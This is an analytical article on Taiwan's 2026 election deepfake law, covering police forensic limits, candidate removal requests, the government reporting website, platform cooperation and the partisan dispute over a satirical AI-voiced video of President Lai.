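California's experience is an argument for keeping Taiwan's law narrow. California's much broader law, AB 2839, let candidates, election officials and any voter who received a deceptive election deepfake sue the people who spread it. A federal judge blocked it in October 2024, within weeks of its enactment, and barred it permanently in August 2025 because it violated the right to free speech. Nobody has brought a constitutional challenge against Taiwan's law, perhaps because its safeguards are sound, or because nobody uses the law and so nobody has had a reason to sue.

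Candidates may also have decided that a request wasn't worth their time. The police examination costs money and takes an unknown number of days, while a platform can remove a fake under its own rules at any time. In 2026 candidates could also report a fake through a faster government website, as Shen's team did with the clone of his voice, according to SETN. The website gave candidates little reason to turn to Article 51-3 in 2026, but it doesn't explain why nobody made a request in 2024 or 2025.

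### The Cheng Wen-tsan video

The best-known inconclusive examination, from 2023, was of a video that appeared to show Cheng Wen-tsan, then vice-premier, entering a hotel room with a woman. According to Lin, the police said they could not conclusively establish that it was inauthentic. Cheng could not have used Article 51-3 because he was not standing in the January 2024 election, but a candidate with the same result would not have got past the examination stage.

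Detection software looks for traces that editing or AI generation leaves behind, and estimates how likely a clip is to be synthetic. Copying, compressing or re-uploading a clip can remove some of those traces, so a video that has passed through several chat groups is harder to examine than the original file, which the victim of a fake rarely has.

Software that checks a video for traces of AI also cannot confirm who appears in it. If somebody filmed a lookalike with an ordinary camera and put a politician's name in the caption, the footage would contain no such traces. The examiner might correctly report that nobody had altered the video, and many voters would take this as confirmation that the politician was in it.

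An inconclusive result can therefore leave a candidate worse off than if she had never applied. She has paid the fee and waited, and her opponents can now say that even the police could not call the video fake. A candidate who knows this might well issue a denial without applying to the police.

Some material is much easier to examine than other material. The Investigation Bureau reached a result on the Ko recording, but success with one audio clip is weak evidence of how well the same tools would work on blurry footage of a hotel corridor.

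### Can one bureau examine everything?

At a committee hearing on 16 July 2026, Hsu Hsin-ying, a KMT legislator who was running for chief of Hsinchu County, questioned whether the police had the capacity to examine deepfakes. Under Article 51-3, candidates must apply to the police, but she pointed out that only the national Criminal Investigation Bureau had the software. Candidates would go first to their local police station, where officers had neither the equipment nor the training for the work. She asked what would happen if more than a hundred cases arrived in a single day in the last week of the campaign. 匯流新聞網 reported her remarks in *揭「AI深偽抹黑」鑑識漏洞 徐欣瑩憂恐動搖年底選舉* (2026).

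Hsu compared this to the long queues at polling stations in 2018, when Taiwan held referendums on the same day as its local elections. A queue for examinations would be worse in one respect, because a correction issued after the vote would be too late to inform voters.

匯流新聞網 reports no official reply on this point, though the CEC did answer her question at the hearing about the security of the vote-counting system. Six weeks earlier, on 3 June, the acting prosecutor general, Hsu Hsi-hsiang, had asked the Criminal Investigation Bureau and the Investigation Bureau to get better at identifying deepfakes and to work quickly during the election, according to CNA. His request shows that officials knew speed could be a problem, but better tools at two national bureaus would not give a county police station any of its own.

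The second bureau, the Investigation Bureau, might not help candidates much either, because it belongs to the Ministry of Justice and Article 51-3 refers to a finding by a police agency. Read literally, the article would not let candidates use the bureau's findings to start the two-day deadline. Prosecutors can still use such findings in a criminal case, or show them to a platform and ask it to remove the material.

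Prosecutors built a separate channel for serious cases. At the 3 June meeting, Hsu Hsi-hsiang told every district prosecutors' office to set up a centre for major disinformation, and gave the Taipei office responsibility for major national deepfake cases. The Taipei centre opened the next day with a chief prosecutor as its executive secretary, three dedicated prosecutors and a point of contact with both bureaus, according to Washinmura's *Taipei District Prosecutors Office Establishes National Deepfake Disinformation Processing Center* (2026). The centres can publish corrections, notify platforms and ask the Criminal Investigation Bureau to have a website's domain name blocked. Blocking can make a whole site hard to reach, but it does not work against a single Facebook post.

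On 30 October, a faked recording was circulating that accused Shen of doing business in the United States and taking kickbacks on procurement. The interior minister, Liu Shyh-fang, again urged candidates that day to send such material to the National Police Agency for examination and said that platforms would remove confirmed fakes within two days, SETN reported. Hsu Hsin-ying had criticised this procedure, and Liu's statement left open what would happen if many candidates used it at once.

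The Criminal Investigation Bureau accepted 21 requests for deepfake examinations during the election period, 13 of which related to the Election and Recall Act. Candidates applied and paid under Article 51-3 in only two of those 13 cases, although about 19,100 people stood for office.

The overload that Hsu feared did not happen on anything like the scale she described. This is weak evidence that the bureau could have coped with it, because 21 cases over a whole campaign is a much lighter load than a hundred in a day, and the ministry's published figures do not include how long the examinations took.

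The 21 cases may not all be confirmed deepfakes. 林 reported that the police had "found" 21, while 東森美洲電視 reported that the bureau had accepted 21 for examination. The second account is more specific and more likely to be right. If it is, the number of confirmed fakes could be anything from zero to 21.

### Chen Su-yueh's case in Changhua

The case of Chen Su-yueh, a DPP legislator running for chief of Changhua County, came close to a public test of the law in September. Her campaign had found a video on social media in which two other contenders complained about how hard the election was, and a figure resembling Chen then said that she could win lying down. According to 三星傳媒's *遭深偽AI製作不實影片 民進黨陳素月總部提告* (2026), her campaign said that she had never spoken those words and that somebody had paid to promote the clip.

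The campaign went to the police on 9 September. The next morning it held a press conference with four lawyers and announced that it had written to the platform demanding removal within two days under the Election and Recall Act. 互傳媒's *陳素月競選團隊遏止AI深偽抹黑 公布檢舉專線捍衛民主* (2026) gives the fullest account. The table compares what the campaign did with what Article 51-3 requires.

| Step | Chen's case |
|---|---|
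| The applicant is a candidate or preparing to stand | Yes, for county chief |
| The election notice is out | Almost certainly, since candidates for other Changhua posts were already registering in early September |
| She pays for a police examination | She reported the video on 9 September; the news reports mention no application for an examination |
| The police find that it is a deepfake | No finding reported |
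| She sends the platform a request with the finding | The campaign announced a letter on 10 September, but mentioned no finding |
| She copies in the election commission | Not mentioned |
| The platform acts within two days | Both reports date from 10 September, before the deadline |

At the press conference the campaign showed its own comparison of the footage and a receipt from the police. The receipt shows only that the police had taken the case, not that they had examined the video or certified it as a deepfake. The campaign would surely have displayed a finding if it had one, and one day would have been very little time to get it. Chen's lawyers most likely cited the law's two-day deadline before they had met the condition that makes it binding. The platform could still have removed the video voluntarily.

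Chen's letter was probably not the first formal removal request under the law. Lin wrote on 1 October that the Taiwanese press had reaffirmed the zero figure the week before, about two weeks after Chen's press conference. If the figure was up to date, the commission had either not received a copy of Chen's letter or not counted it as a valid request.

Chen may have applied for an examination later, as the Interior Ministry has not named the two candidates who paid for one in 2026. Their applications show that candidates have used the first half of the procedure. The published figures do not show whether the police certified either fake or whether either candidate then demanded its removal, so there is still no known case of the full procedure being used.

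Even with a police examination, the video would have been hard to judge. If Chen never said she could win lying down, that is easy to prove, but the police would also have had to decide whether viewers were likely to believe she had. Three rivals taking turns to discuss their chances sounds rather like a comedy sketch, and the video's maker could plausibly have said it was one. The paid advertising makes an innocent joke somewhat less likely but doesn't rule it out.

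Investigators could also look for the source through the advertising. Under the same act, a platform that runs election advertisements must check that the buyer is not from abroad or from mainland China, Hong Kong or Macau. It must keep the advertisement, the audience settings and the buyer's signed declaration for four years. If the promoted video counted as an election advertisement, the platform should have had a record of who paid for it, even if the police could not certify the video as fake. The DPP's county chair said a specialist police unit was following both the digital trail and the money.

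### False text, pictures and the December proposals

On 3 December, five days after the vote, the Interior Ministry reviewed how the law had worked and said it needed improvement. Chang Jung-hsing, the head of the National Police Agency, told reporters that the law clearly regulated only deepfake audio and video, not text or pictures. 林 adds that platforms have no legal duty to remove other false election messages, so the police depend on each platform's own rules.

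Chang's statement about pictures is open to dispute, because the Chinese word in Article 51-3, 影像, can mean a still image as well as a video. A candidate could argue that an AI-made photograph of her accepting a bribe shows a fabricated action and is therefore a deepfake. The police would probably refuse to examine it if they share their chief's reading. This argument would not apply to a real photograph with a false caption, or to a made-up quotation in plain text.

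These gaps cover much of what the police actually deal with. Ten days before the vote, the Criminal Investigation Bureau listed six common types of election disinformation, which 張 (2026), in *選舉倒數10天！假訊息案件激增 刑事局公布6大常見選舉假訊息*, sets out:

- smears against candidates and their families and friends
- distorted accounts of local government policy
- invented polls
- messages in the name of an agency, news outlet or candidate
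- wrong information about how or when to vote
- rumours of vote-rigging

A forger can do all of these without imitating anyone's voice or face. AI makes the text and pictures cheaper to produce, but Article 51-3 treats a false story about a candidate the same way whether a person or a machine wrote it.

The police can use Article 104 to prosecute whoever made the material, if they can find them, but they can only ask for its removal. During the campaign they reported 57 items to platforms. By 3 December, after the election, platforms had removed 27, the authorities had dealt with one by blocking a domain name, and police were still following up on the other 29, just over half of the total, according to 東森美洲電視. Some of those 29 may have been lawful opinions that the platforms were right to leave up, but the published totals don't show whether any were.

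The ministry responded by studying a compulsory removal system for false messages, modelled on the one for deepfakes. The two are only partly comparable, because an examiner can look for signs that software produced a candidate's voice, but no forensic test can show whether she took a kickback. Somebody would have to investigate the claim itself, perhaps within days and during a campaign. A false polling date is simple to check against the official notice, so a removal duty limited to errors of that kind would be much easier to defend than one covering every disputed accusation. The ministry has not said which kinds of false message its system would cover.

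It also proposed examining identity checks for social media users, together with the Ministry of Digital Affairs. Police had noticed many similar comments appearing within a short time under some candidates' posts, which suggested coordinated accounts. The checks would be modelled on those that online advertising platforms already carry out on their customers. Such a rule would make it harder to create accounts in bulk, like the 27 clusters of near-identical names on Threads. It would be less effective against an operator who rents accounts from real people in Taiwan, and it would require millions of ordinary users to identify themselves to a foreign company before they could post.

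Neither proposal was a bill. SETN reported that the ministry said it would work on both with other agencies, and on removals with the platforms too, as part of a wider review of the Election and Recall Act and the Political Parties Act. Even if false text were removed and users' identities were checked, only candidates and parties to a recall could use the existing procedure, and only after the official notice.

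## The reporting website and cooperation with social media platforms

A candidate with a police finding still has to get it to someone at Facebook or TikTok who will act on it. In autumn 2026 the government launched a website for this, whose Chinese name means roughly "election AI deepfake reporting network". On 5 November, Meta removed a faked video of Puma Shen 73 minutes after his campaign reported it through the website. Meta also took down the nearly 2,700 Threads accounts that officials had reported, but under its own rules.

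### Who runs the website

In late August, while the CEC was still setting up its task force and the reporting platform, it planned to assess candidates' reports itself, according to Radio Free Asia. By November this seemed to have changed. Shen's campaign told SETN that the Ministry of Digital Affairs had built the website, the police examined the fakes, and the ministry simply informed the commission of each request.

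The November account is probably right about how the website worked, because the campaign had just used it, whereas Radio Free Asia was describing a plan. The account also makes practical sense, because the police had the detection software and the ministry knew the companies. *Ministry of Digital Affairs Strengthens Efforts to Combat Fraud at the Source* describes the ministry's work with Meta, Google, LINE and TikTok against online scams. Shen's campaign said the election website had fast channels to the same four companies.

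The website opened between 31 August and 5 November, probably by 30 October, when Shen's team successfully reported an earlier fake. Candidates therefore had it for at most three months before the vote, and perhaps for only a few weeks.

To use the reporting website, a person whose voice or face has been faked first gets a forensic report from the police, then proves their identity on the site and submits the case. The ministry checks it, asks the platform to remove the material and notifies the commission. Police described the same sequence on 11 November. Voters can't use this process to report a fake of someone else, but they can still use the platform's ordinary "report" button.

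The ministry approved Shen's report in three minutes or less. That is enough time to confirm that a police document is genuine and matches the link, but not to examine a recording. The police had already done the substantive assessment.

The work of the commission's task force is less clear, because public accounts do not describe its members or any case it handled. Under the election law, the commission can fine a platform that ignores a valid request, so it needs to know when each request went out.

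The website seems to be a quicker way of using Article 51-3 rather than an alternative to it. Shen's team had a police finding, the platform received a removal request and the commission received notice, which are the main steps in the article. The Interior Ministry's totals did not show whether any candidate had completed the procedure in 2026. The campaign's account suggests that Shen did, if the police issued his report under that article and not as part of an ordinary criminal investigation.

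### The 73 minutes

The video was on Reels, Facebook's short-video feed, and used a clone of Shen's voice. According to Tsai Yi-kai, a spokesperson for Shen's campaign, the campaign reported the video at 11:43 a.m., the ministry finished its check within three minutes, and Meta had removed the video by 12:56 p.m.

The law gives a platform two days, and Meta took about a fortieth of that time. SETN's figures come from the campaign of a DPP candidate, who had reason to praise a ministry in a DPP government. But the figures are precise and Meta could easily have contradicted them, so there is no particular reason to doubt them.

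The bigger problem is that the 73 minutes were counted only from when the police issued their report. They exclude the time the campaign took to find the video after it was uploaded and the time the police took to examine it. The campaign did not say how long either took. If the examination had taken seven days, as the identification of one deepfake from the 2024 campaign did, voters could have watched the video for a week and the campaign could still have reported a removal in 73 minutes.

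On 30 October the campaign reported a deepfake on Threads, which was removed the next day. The faked recording about kickbacks was circulating that same day. If the Facebook video used the same recording, the audio had been online for at least six days before the second report. The campaign called the Facebook video "another" one and did not say whether it used the same words.

Tsai said that candidates used to worry that official letters would still be going back and forth on polling day, and that the website had shortened a process of possibly several days to about an hour. The website speeds up the paperwork but not the police examination, which is likely to be the longest wait for a difficult video.

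The conditions on 5 November were also favourable, as it was shortly before lunch on a Thursday, more than three weeks before the vote. The ambush the DPP had warned of would more likely have come on the evening of Friday 27 November, when a candidate would have needed a police examiner, a ministry official and a Meta reviewer to all act within a few hours. Nobody has published evidence of how the system would have performed in that situation.

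Removing the more than 500 "noxparable" videos through the website would also have required a police report for each one, or at least for each distinct fake. The website is designed for a single damaging fake of a single candidate, so it works poorly against someone who can make a new one every day.

### Missing totals

The ministry does not appear to have published how many reports the election website received, how many it rejected, or how many requests each platform accepted or refused. Nor does it appear to have published a breakdown by party. Shen's two reports, both successful, are the only ones whose outcome is public.

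Two successes announced by the person who benefited are weak evidence of how other people's submissions fared, because campaigns are more likely to publicise a success than a rejection. The website probably received few submissions, though, since it required a police report and the police accepted only 21 requests for deepfake examinations in the whole election period.

The ministry does publish such figures for scams. In July it announced that its separate website for reporting online fraud had received more than 1.1 million reports and that government agencies had got over 540,000 scam messages removed, according to 台灣大紀元's *網路詐騙通報破百萬 林宜敬：下架逾54萬則、成本降至111元* (2026). That is roughly one removal for every two reports, though many people may have reported the same message. An equivalent count for election deepfakes would be far smaller and easier to compile.

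Police took up 316 cases of election disinformation in all, most of them on Facebook and Threads, 林 reported. Meta owns both services, so its response matters more than any other company's. The 316 are criminal cases covering every kind of false claim, so they only partly substitute for figures on reports to the website.

By 3 December, platforms had removed fewer than half of the items that police asked them to take down. Shen's reports were more successful, perhaps because a forensic finding and a possible fine make a company pay attention, but two cases are too few to show this.

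A breakdown of requests by party would be useful even if the numbers were tiny. The ministry that forwards the requests is run by the governing party, and the only candidate known to have used the channel, Shen, belongs to that party. An innocent explanation is quite plausible, since Shen was one of the main targets of deepfakes in 2026. If KMT candidates also filed reports and got removals just as quickly, publishing that would be the simplest way to answer suspicions of favouritism.

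### The plan for AI labels

Labels are meant to help with the far larger amount of AI material that nobody reports to the police. Newtalk's *數發部擬推3機制 促Meta等平台落實AI生成影像標示* (2026) sets out a three-layer plan that Tsai Shou-chuan, head of the ministry's digital strategy department, described in October. The ministry had been discussing the plan with Meta, Google, LINE, trade associations and academics since early in the year.

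#### Disclosure by the uploader

In the first layer, the platform gives users a box to tick when they upload an AI-made image or video, and then displays a label. The ministry wanted a label that people would notice, but was not asking for a standard size, position or design. Tsai gave YouTube as a bad example because it placed its AI notice below the video description, where viewers saw it only if they expanded the text. The ministry wanted the notice in a separate field directly under the video.

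Self-labelling works for people who have nothing to hide, such as a campaign that uses AI to illustrate a new tram line. Somebody who has put Shen's face on a man taking drugs will not tick the box to declare that the video was made with AI. Once viewers are used to seeing labels on AI videos, they may also assume that unlabelled videos are real, which would help forgers.

#### Detection by the platform

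The second layer is for uploaders who don't disclose that an image is AI-made. Tsai said most such images carry a hidden mark that software can read. The mark can be a note stored with the file or a faint pattern in the picture itself. The platform scans each upload and automatically adds the label if it finds a mark.

Tsai acknowledged that people can deliberately remove or damage these marks, and that platforms may miss some because they handle so much material. A screenshot is enough to remove a note stored with a picture file, although a pattern in the picture itself may survive. A professional operator can also run a freely downloadable model on their own computer and switch the marking off. The second layer is therefore most likely to catch careless amateurs and people who forgot to tick the box.

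Tsai spoke of AI-generated images and video, but it is unclear how the plan would treat real footage with a cloned voice. Forgers used this method for most of the fakes of legislators that spread in late 2024. A system that scans only the picture would miss such clips because the footage is genuine.

#### Correction after a complaint

In the third layer, government agencies, ordinary users and the people shown in a video can complain about material that the earlier layers missed. The platform then labels the material or deals with it under its community rules. If a fake is part of a fraud or otherwise violates someone's rights, the ministry would discuss with the platform whether to label it or take it down.

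People can report a video only after somebody has seen it, so this defence always comes late. It also depends on people distinguishing real complaints from malicious ones, which Meta had serious trouble doing in June. Complainants must also have access to the material, which rules out most of what circulates in private LINE groups.

#### How far the companies had got

Tsai said Google was moving fastest, while Meta was still making technical adjustments. LINE planned to start by labelling advertisements and other public content, because labelling one-to-one and group chats would raise privacy problems. Newtalk's account does not mention TikTok, although fact-checkers had found many deepfakes of Taiwanese politicians there.

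Progress was therefore slowest where it would have mattered most in this election, since the police found most of their disinformation cases on Meta's services. The companies had barely five weeks before the vote when Newtalk published the plan on 25 October, and Tsai mentioned no deadline or penalty, so the plan is best read as preparation for 2028. The law professor King Meng-hua had called in July for a legal duty to disclose AI-made political content, but the ministry's plan relied, at least at that stage, on persuading the companies.

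### What platforms can remove under their own rules

Every large platform has rules on fake accounts, impersonation and manipulated media, and can enforce them without waiting for a police report. These rules allow it to take action that Article 51-3 does not provide for. It can protect people who are not candidates, including a president halfway through his term, and it can act a year before the election or on polling day. It can also remove text, and take down every copy it finds rather than only the one in the complaint.

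Most importantly, a platform can remove accounts because of how they behave. Radio Free Asia pointed out that a system for reporting deepfakes of candidates is of little use against a coordinated network whose members post opinions, or misleading claims that nobody can clearly disprove. Someone who posts that they are disappointed with the DPP and will not vote has not broken any election law. But if one operator runs ninety accounts posting such messages under false names, the platform can close them all without deciding whether any post was true.

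In October, 三立新聞網 reported that Taiwanese security officials had a task-force arrangement with Meta and other companies. Officials may have used it to send Meta the lists of Threads accounts, though neither side has said exactly how the lists were delivered. A Meta spokesperson told Reuters, in a story carried by AsiaOne, that the company would keep acting against accounts that broke its policies, but did not mention Taiwanese law.

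Governments elsewhere have fewer legal options when a company refuses to cooperate. Lin describes a second Californian law, AB 2655, which would have required large platforms to remove or label seriously deceptive election content. In August 2025 a federal judge permanently blocked it, ruling that it conflicted with Section 230, the American statute that protects platforms from liability for what their users post. California has appealed. Taiwan can threaten a fine over a certified deepfake of a candidate, which may make Meta more willing to cooperate on other matters.

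#### What the public can't see

When a platform receives a removal request under the election law, the commission gets a copy and the platform has to preserve the material. Article 51-3 requires neither step when a platform acts only on its own rules, and the company decides what to tell the public.

The public therefore has to decide which of two interested parties to believe about what the Threads accounts had posted. Meta could settle much of the dispute by giving independent researchers an archive of the deleted posts.

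It can also be unclear whether the government or the platform is responsible for a removal. If an official asks Meta to remove a post because it is illegal, a court can eventually rule on whether it was. If the official instead points out that an account seems to break Meta's rules, Meta closes it as a private company, and the owner may never learn that the government was involved. This hardly matters for an account that a contractor made in a batch of ninety, but it would matter a great deal to a real person who was mistaken for a fake because of a strange username and a dislike of the DPP.

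#### The June suspensions

From 14 June, five months before the vote, Meta suspended Taiwanese accounts on Facebook, Instagram and Threads without warning, many of them by mistake. Its systems had classed many adult users as under 13, including well-known influencers and political commentators. The Ministry of Digital Affairs estimated that Meta had wrongly suspended several thousand ordinary users and more than 200 media organisations and public figures of all parties, according to 三立新聞網's *快訊／Meta封號風波！數發部證實逾千個帳號被誤封 現近9成已恢復* (2026).

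The ministry said that some prominent accounts attract malicious complaints because so many people follow them, and that Meta's system had then wrongly put these accounts first in line for suspension. If this is correct, a crowd of people or fake accounts could silence a candidate without a deepfake, by reporting the candidate's account until Meta's software suspends it. The ministry did not say who had filed the complaints, and its explanation does not show that anyone had coordinated them.

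Users who could not get an answer from Meta turned to the government, and the dispute soon became partisan. Huang Kuo-chang, the chair of the Taiwan People's Party, and its founder, Ko Wen-je, accused the ministry of not doing its job and mocked it as Meta's customer service centre. The minister, Lin Yi-jing, replied that one of their own legislators had asked him to set up something much like that. An official from their party then pointed to similar criticism of the ministry by a DPP legislator, as 周 (2026) recounts in *林宜敬發文「民眾黨負責酸」 白營翻出郭國文也批過數發部*.

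Despite trading insults, the parties agreed that people needed somewhere to take their complaints. Taiwanese users who lose an account have to appeal to the company that suspended it, though a ministry can pass on their complaints. By 4 p.m. on 17 June, nearly nine in ten of the wrongly suspended accounts were working again, but perhaps several hundred people were still locked out after three days. A candidate who lost her accounts for that long from the Wednesday before the vote would be without them for the rest of the campaign.

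## Political parody and the risk of partisan policing

Six weeks after Meta's mistaken suspensions in June, the KMT accused Taiwan's police of trying to silence a satirist over a short video in which a cancer-causing chemical speaks in what sounds like President Lai's voice. Nobody has shown any foreign involvement in the video. But the Criminal Investigation Bureau, which went to the satirist's home, is also the police unit that examines suspected deepfakes for candidates, so the public has to trust it to treat all parties alike.

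### The video and the visit

Wei Chun-yu, who used to run the KMT's new media department, produced the satirical series *Principal Lyle* during the 2025 recall campaign. On Friday 24 July 2026 his team released *油不得你*, which puts the word for "oil" into a phrase meaning roughly "it's out of your control". The video promoted a KMT protest the next day over the government's handling of a food scandal, in which a manufacturer's own tests had found too much benzopyrene in its soybean oil. The narrator begins with "My name is benzopyrene", in a voice that Lin describes as nearly indistinguishable from Lai's.

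Officers went to Wei's home on the day of the protest. According to the broadcaster TVBS, the bureau said somebody had complained that the video used AI to synthesise the president's voice. Wei said the officers wanted to know if the video was his and if he would remove it. The National Police Agency denied that the officers had asked for its removal and said they were only checking facts. The news site ETtoday reported that the officers had come to take a statement and had missed him, which is hard to reconcile with Wei's account unless they spoke to somebody else there or reached him later.

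The DPP's own statement weakens the police account of the removal. On 27 July the party said that police had acted on a complaint and given lawful notice to take the video down, according to 台灣好新聞, though it may simply have been repeating press reports. Two days later the Interior Ministry told the legislature that police had used no coercive measures and had not forced a removal, SETN reported. Unlike the police agency's denial, that wording leaves open the possibility of a polite request. Wei's version therefore seems somewhat more likely, though the published evidence is thin.

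If officers did ask, they had no power under Article 51-3 to insist, because Lai was not a candidate and the election notice had not yet been issued.

### A forgery case about a voice

The Criminal Investigation Bureau concluded that the narration had the hallmarks of AI-generated audio. The Interior Ministry said the video might involve forgery, defamation and breaches of personal data law. On 28 July Taipei prosecutors opened a preliminary case for forging a "quasi-private document", a category that lets the law treat a recording somewhat like a letter or a contract. Newtalk reported the next day that they had not named a defendant.

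The offence doesn't require AI. Lingua Sinica's *demonstration deception* describes an earlier forgery inquiry into a recording in which a prosecutor seemed to bully a suspect. Huang Kuo-chang of the Taiwan People's Party later admitted that he had made the recording himself. It purported to show a real interrogation, whereas Wei's narrator introduces itself as a chemical.

Chiang Wan-an, the KMT mayor of Taipei, then said that he had asked Wei's team for the video, and told the government to pursue him instead of junior staff. Chang Ming-yu, a DPP candidate for Taipei's city council, responded on 3 August by filing a complaint accusing Chiang of instigating the video, 中央社 reported. A KMT councillor filed a complaint the same day against Huang Wei-che, the DPP mayor of Tainan, over faked recordings of Chiang.

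Prosecutors do not appear to have announced a charge against Wei or a decision to drop the voice case. The video was still online on 1 October. In September, prosecutors dropped a separate copyright complaint against him, which the makers of the television drama *Zero Day Attack* had brought over one of his recall-campaign videos. Yang Chih-yu, another of the accused, told reporters that the dispute concerned two seconds of footage of silvergrass, and that repeated questioning had taken up their time and could frighten other creators, according to Newtalk. The copyright decision has no bearing on whether the Lai voice was a forgery, but Yang's account shows how an investigation can be a burden even when it ends without a charge.

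### What listeners could have believed

Two arguments support acting against a video like Wei's. The first is that it may deceive listeners. Chin Meng-hua, the law scholar introduced earlier as King Meng-hua, told ETtoday that once an imitation misleads people into thinking the president said something, it stops being political humour and may be a crime. The second is that people have rights over their own voices. The Presidential Office accepted that the law protects parody but said this did not cover using a person's voice without permission. The DPP added that the Supreme Court had recognised a voiceprint as personal data.

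The two sides were partly answering different questions about deception. Police said that people could mistake the voice for Lai's, according to AI Incident Database's *Incident 1647*. Chiang said that ordinary people would not think the president himself was speaking. Both can be right, because a voice can sound exactly like Lai's without anybody believing that the president calls himself benzopyrene. The forensic finding doesn't settle whether listeners were deceived, because it concerns only how somebody made the sound.

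A lawyer with 20 years' experience told 中央社 that deepfakes are not always illegal, but that one may be criminal if ordinary people would take it for the real person's own work or words. By that test the case against Wei looks weak, since the first line makes clear that the video is a joke. The case still has some basis, because people scrolling through a feed often start a video in the middle, and Lai really had narrated a DPP video only days earlier, as 創新聞 reported on 20 July. Someone who missed the opening might have thought Lai was reading a public health notice. Playing the video to a few hundred people and asking them who was speaking would provide much better evidence than either party's assurances.

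The ownership argument covers more cases because it applies even when nobody is fooled. This is a problem when the voice belongs to a president, since politicians rarely consent to ridicule and a strict consent rule would let them veto satire of themselves. The best reply is that a satirist can hire an impressionist, and Wei's joke would probably still have worked that way. But an impressionist good enough to pass for Lai would raise the same worry about misleading voters without using any of his voice data, so deception seems to be the more serious concern in politics.

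The DPP also asked whether the KMT would let fraudsters clone people's voices and call it free speech. This comparison is weak because a fraudster lies to take somebody's money, and parliament can ban that without deciding anything about political jokes. Taiwan already punishes fraud that uses synthetic voices or images with one to seven years in prison, as the lawyer 陳曉鳴 pointed out in an August column.

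Chen Chih-hsiung, dean of the law school at National Yang Ming Chiao Tung University, went further than Chin. He called the video "voiceprint fraud" and a national security problem, and recalled the fake video from early in the Ukraine war in which President Zelensky seemed to order his people to surrender. But the video of Lai advertised a street protest, which is far less dangerous than a fake order from him during a Chinese attack. Such an order could be disastrous and would justify very fast action.

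SETN reported that Chen also thought the video might fall under the election law because many parties had already chosen their candidates. But Article 104 is a poor fit, since most courts apply it only from candidate registration onward, and in July registration was still weeks away.

### A labelled clip, an unlabelled clip and a clip cut from its context

On 31 July, Huang Wei-che travelled to Taipei, told Chiang not to be the "Voldemort" of deepfake technology, and released four recordings of Chiang's voice, disclosing that three were AI fakes, according to SETN's *開戰了！黃偉哲公布「蔣萬安深偽AI音檔」：停止力挺AI深偽犯罪行為*. A Taipei city official, Yin Wei, said that police should investigate Huang as well. SETN reported that Huang replied that he had not come to insult anyone but could not hold himself back. His reply did not address the question of consent.

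Huang told everyone what they were hearing, so he did nothing wrong if the offence is deception. But if the offence is using a voice without permission, he committed it three times, while his party accused Wei of committing it once. Chen Chi-mai, the DPP mayor of Kaohsiung, accepted this the next day, saying that faking a voice without consent is a crime, whether the voice is Lai's or Chiang's (中央社). His position is consistent, but taken literally it would also cover a teacher who clones a politician's voice to show a class how easy it is.

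An unlabelled clip is harder to judge, because the judgment depends entirely on its content. The faked recording of Puma Shen taking kickbacks contained no joke to protect, and voters who believed the voice was his had every reason to take it seriously. Wei's video, by contrast, carried its makers' names and opened with an absurdity. The hardest case for police would fall between the two, such as a voice like Lai's calmly assuring people that the contaminated oil is safe to eat. The author might mean it as satire on official complacency, but some listeners would eat the oil, so the police would have good reason to act quickly whatever the author intended.

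Somebody can cut ten seconds from the middle of a labelled parody and repost the clip without the label, making a harmless recording deceptive. The person who cut the clip is then responsible, but police who start by tracing the voice will probably first find the satirist, whose name is on the original.

Cutting a genuine recording can also change its meaning. In the 2023 clip described by Taiwan FactCheck Center, somebody reversed Lai's meaning by removing one word from a livestream. The edit could mislead a voter as badly as a deepfake, but it involved no cloned voice, so the case for a consent rule barely applies, and a duty to label AI material would not cover it at all.

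### Police teams and the "malicious, false, harmful" test

Eight days before Wei released his video, the KMT legislator Hsu Hsin-ying warned of a dispute like this one. At the 16 July hearing where she questioned the police's forensic capacity, she also objected to new disinformation teams. The Interior Ministry had reported that the National Police Agency was having every police department set one up. The teams were to apply the cabinet's standard for disinformation, usually shortened to three characters meaning "malicious, false, harmful".

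Hsu asked how an ordinary officer could distinguish free speech from malicious disinformation in a few hours, when prosecutors and judges take months. She granted that specific facts are easy to check, but she expected double standards in how police would treat fair comment on public matters, and feared that they would become one camp's tool against another.

Wei's video shows why the test is difficult to apply. The voice was false, but benzopyrene does cause cancer. Wei wanted to damage the government, but opposition parties routinely try to do that, and calling it "malicious" would make most campaign advertising suspect. Lai lost control over how his voice was used, but it is hard to identify much other harm. Two conscientious officers could easily reach opposite conclusions about the video, though they would have no trouble agreeing about a post that gave the wrong polling date.

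In the teams' defence, a court ruling months after the vote does not help a candidate smeared in the final week, and police can only investigate, not convict. But police can also issue a public correction before an investigation is over. If they announce on the Thursday before an election that an accusation is false, and it later turns out to be true, they will have helped a candidate and cannot undo it. Hsu asked the ministry for specific, politically neutral rules on these early corrections.

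匯流新聞網 records no reply from the ministry on that point. The nearest thing to a reply is its 29 July report on the Wei case, which argued that police have a duty to verify when somebody uses deepfakes to impersonate others and spread falsehoods that affect public order or judgement. This reasonably explains why officers may ask questions, but it doesn't help them tell satire from disinformation.

### The charge of selective enforcement

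The KMT's strongest evidence was the speed of the visit. Chen Yi-hsin, the party's head of communications, said the government had spent over a month on the oil without establishing the truth, but had taken only a day to reach a critic's door. According to 台灣好新聞, he asked whether police had finished examining the video when they urged its removal, and what legal basis they had for the request. Chiang thought they had deliberately chosen the day of the protest. The date alone doesn't show that, because police responding quickly to a complaint about Friday's video would also have arrived on Saturday. Another KMT politician, Ling Tao, asked whose phone call the interior minister had taken, but this is only an insinuation without evidence of a call.

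Police do not need a complaint from Lai to investigate forgery, as the DPP legislator Chen Pei-yu told Newtalk. Two opposition politicians, Ko Wen-je and the KMT legislator Lu Ming-che, had used the same legal route when they filed complaints over AI imitations of their voices, and a man surnamed Wang was arrested in March 2026, according to ETtoday. The DPP called the KMT's position hypocritical, recalling that in 2025 Jaw Shaw-kang had described AI fakes of the KMT's Hau Lung-bin as a national security problem. The KMT's position is less contradictory than the DPP made out, because a party can consistently condemn an anonymous fake that pretends to be real and defend a signed joke.

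Comparing similar cases would settle whether police act faster when the imitated politician belongs to the DPP. Huang's clips of Chiang come closest, but Huang was a mayor who announced at a press conference that they were fake, so police had little need to visit him to find out who had released them. The police could publish how many complaints they received about AI voices, how long they took to contact the maker, and which party the imitated politician belonged to. Police moved fast for a DPP president in the Wei case, but without those figures we can't tell whether they would have moved more slowly for a KMT mayor.

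The visit did not silence Wei. 上報 reported that by 27 July his team had released another video, whose title means "The Water Meter Game" ("checking the water meter" is slang for a police visit over something a person posted online). But a mayor spoke up for Wei, and his party offered lawyers. A student with a voice-cloning app and no lawyer might well have deleted the video or never made it, and nobody can count those cases.

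### Proposals for compulsory disclosure

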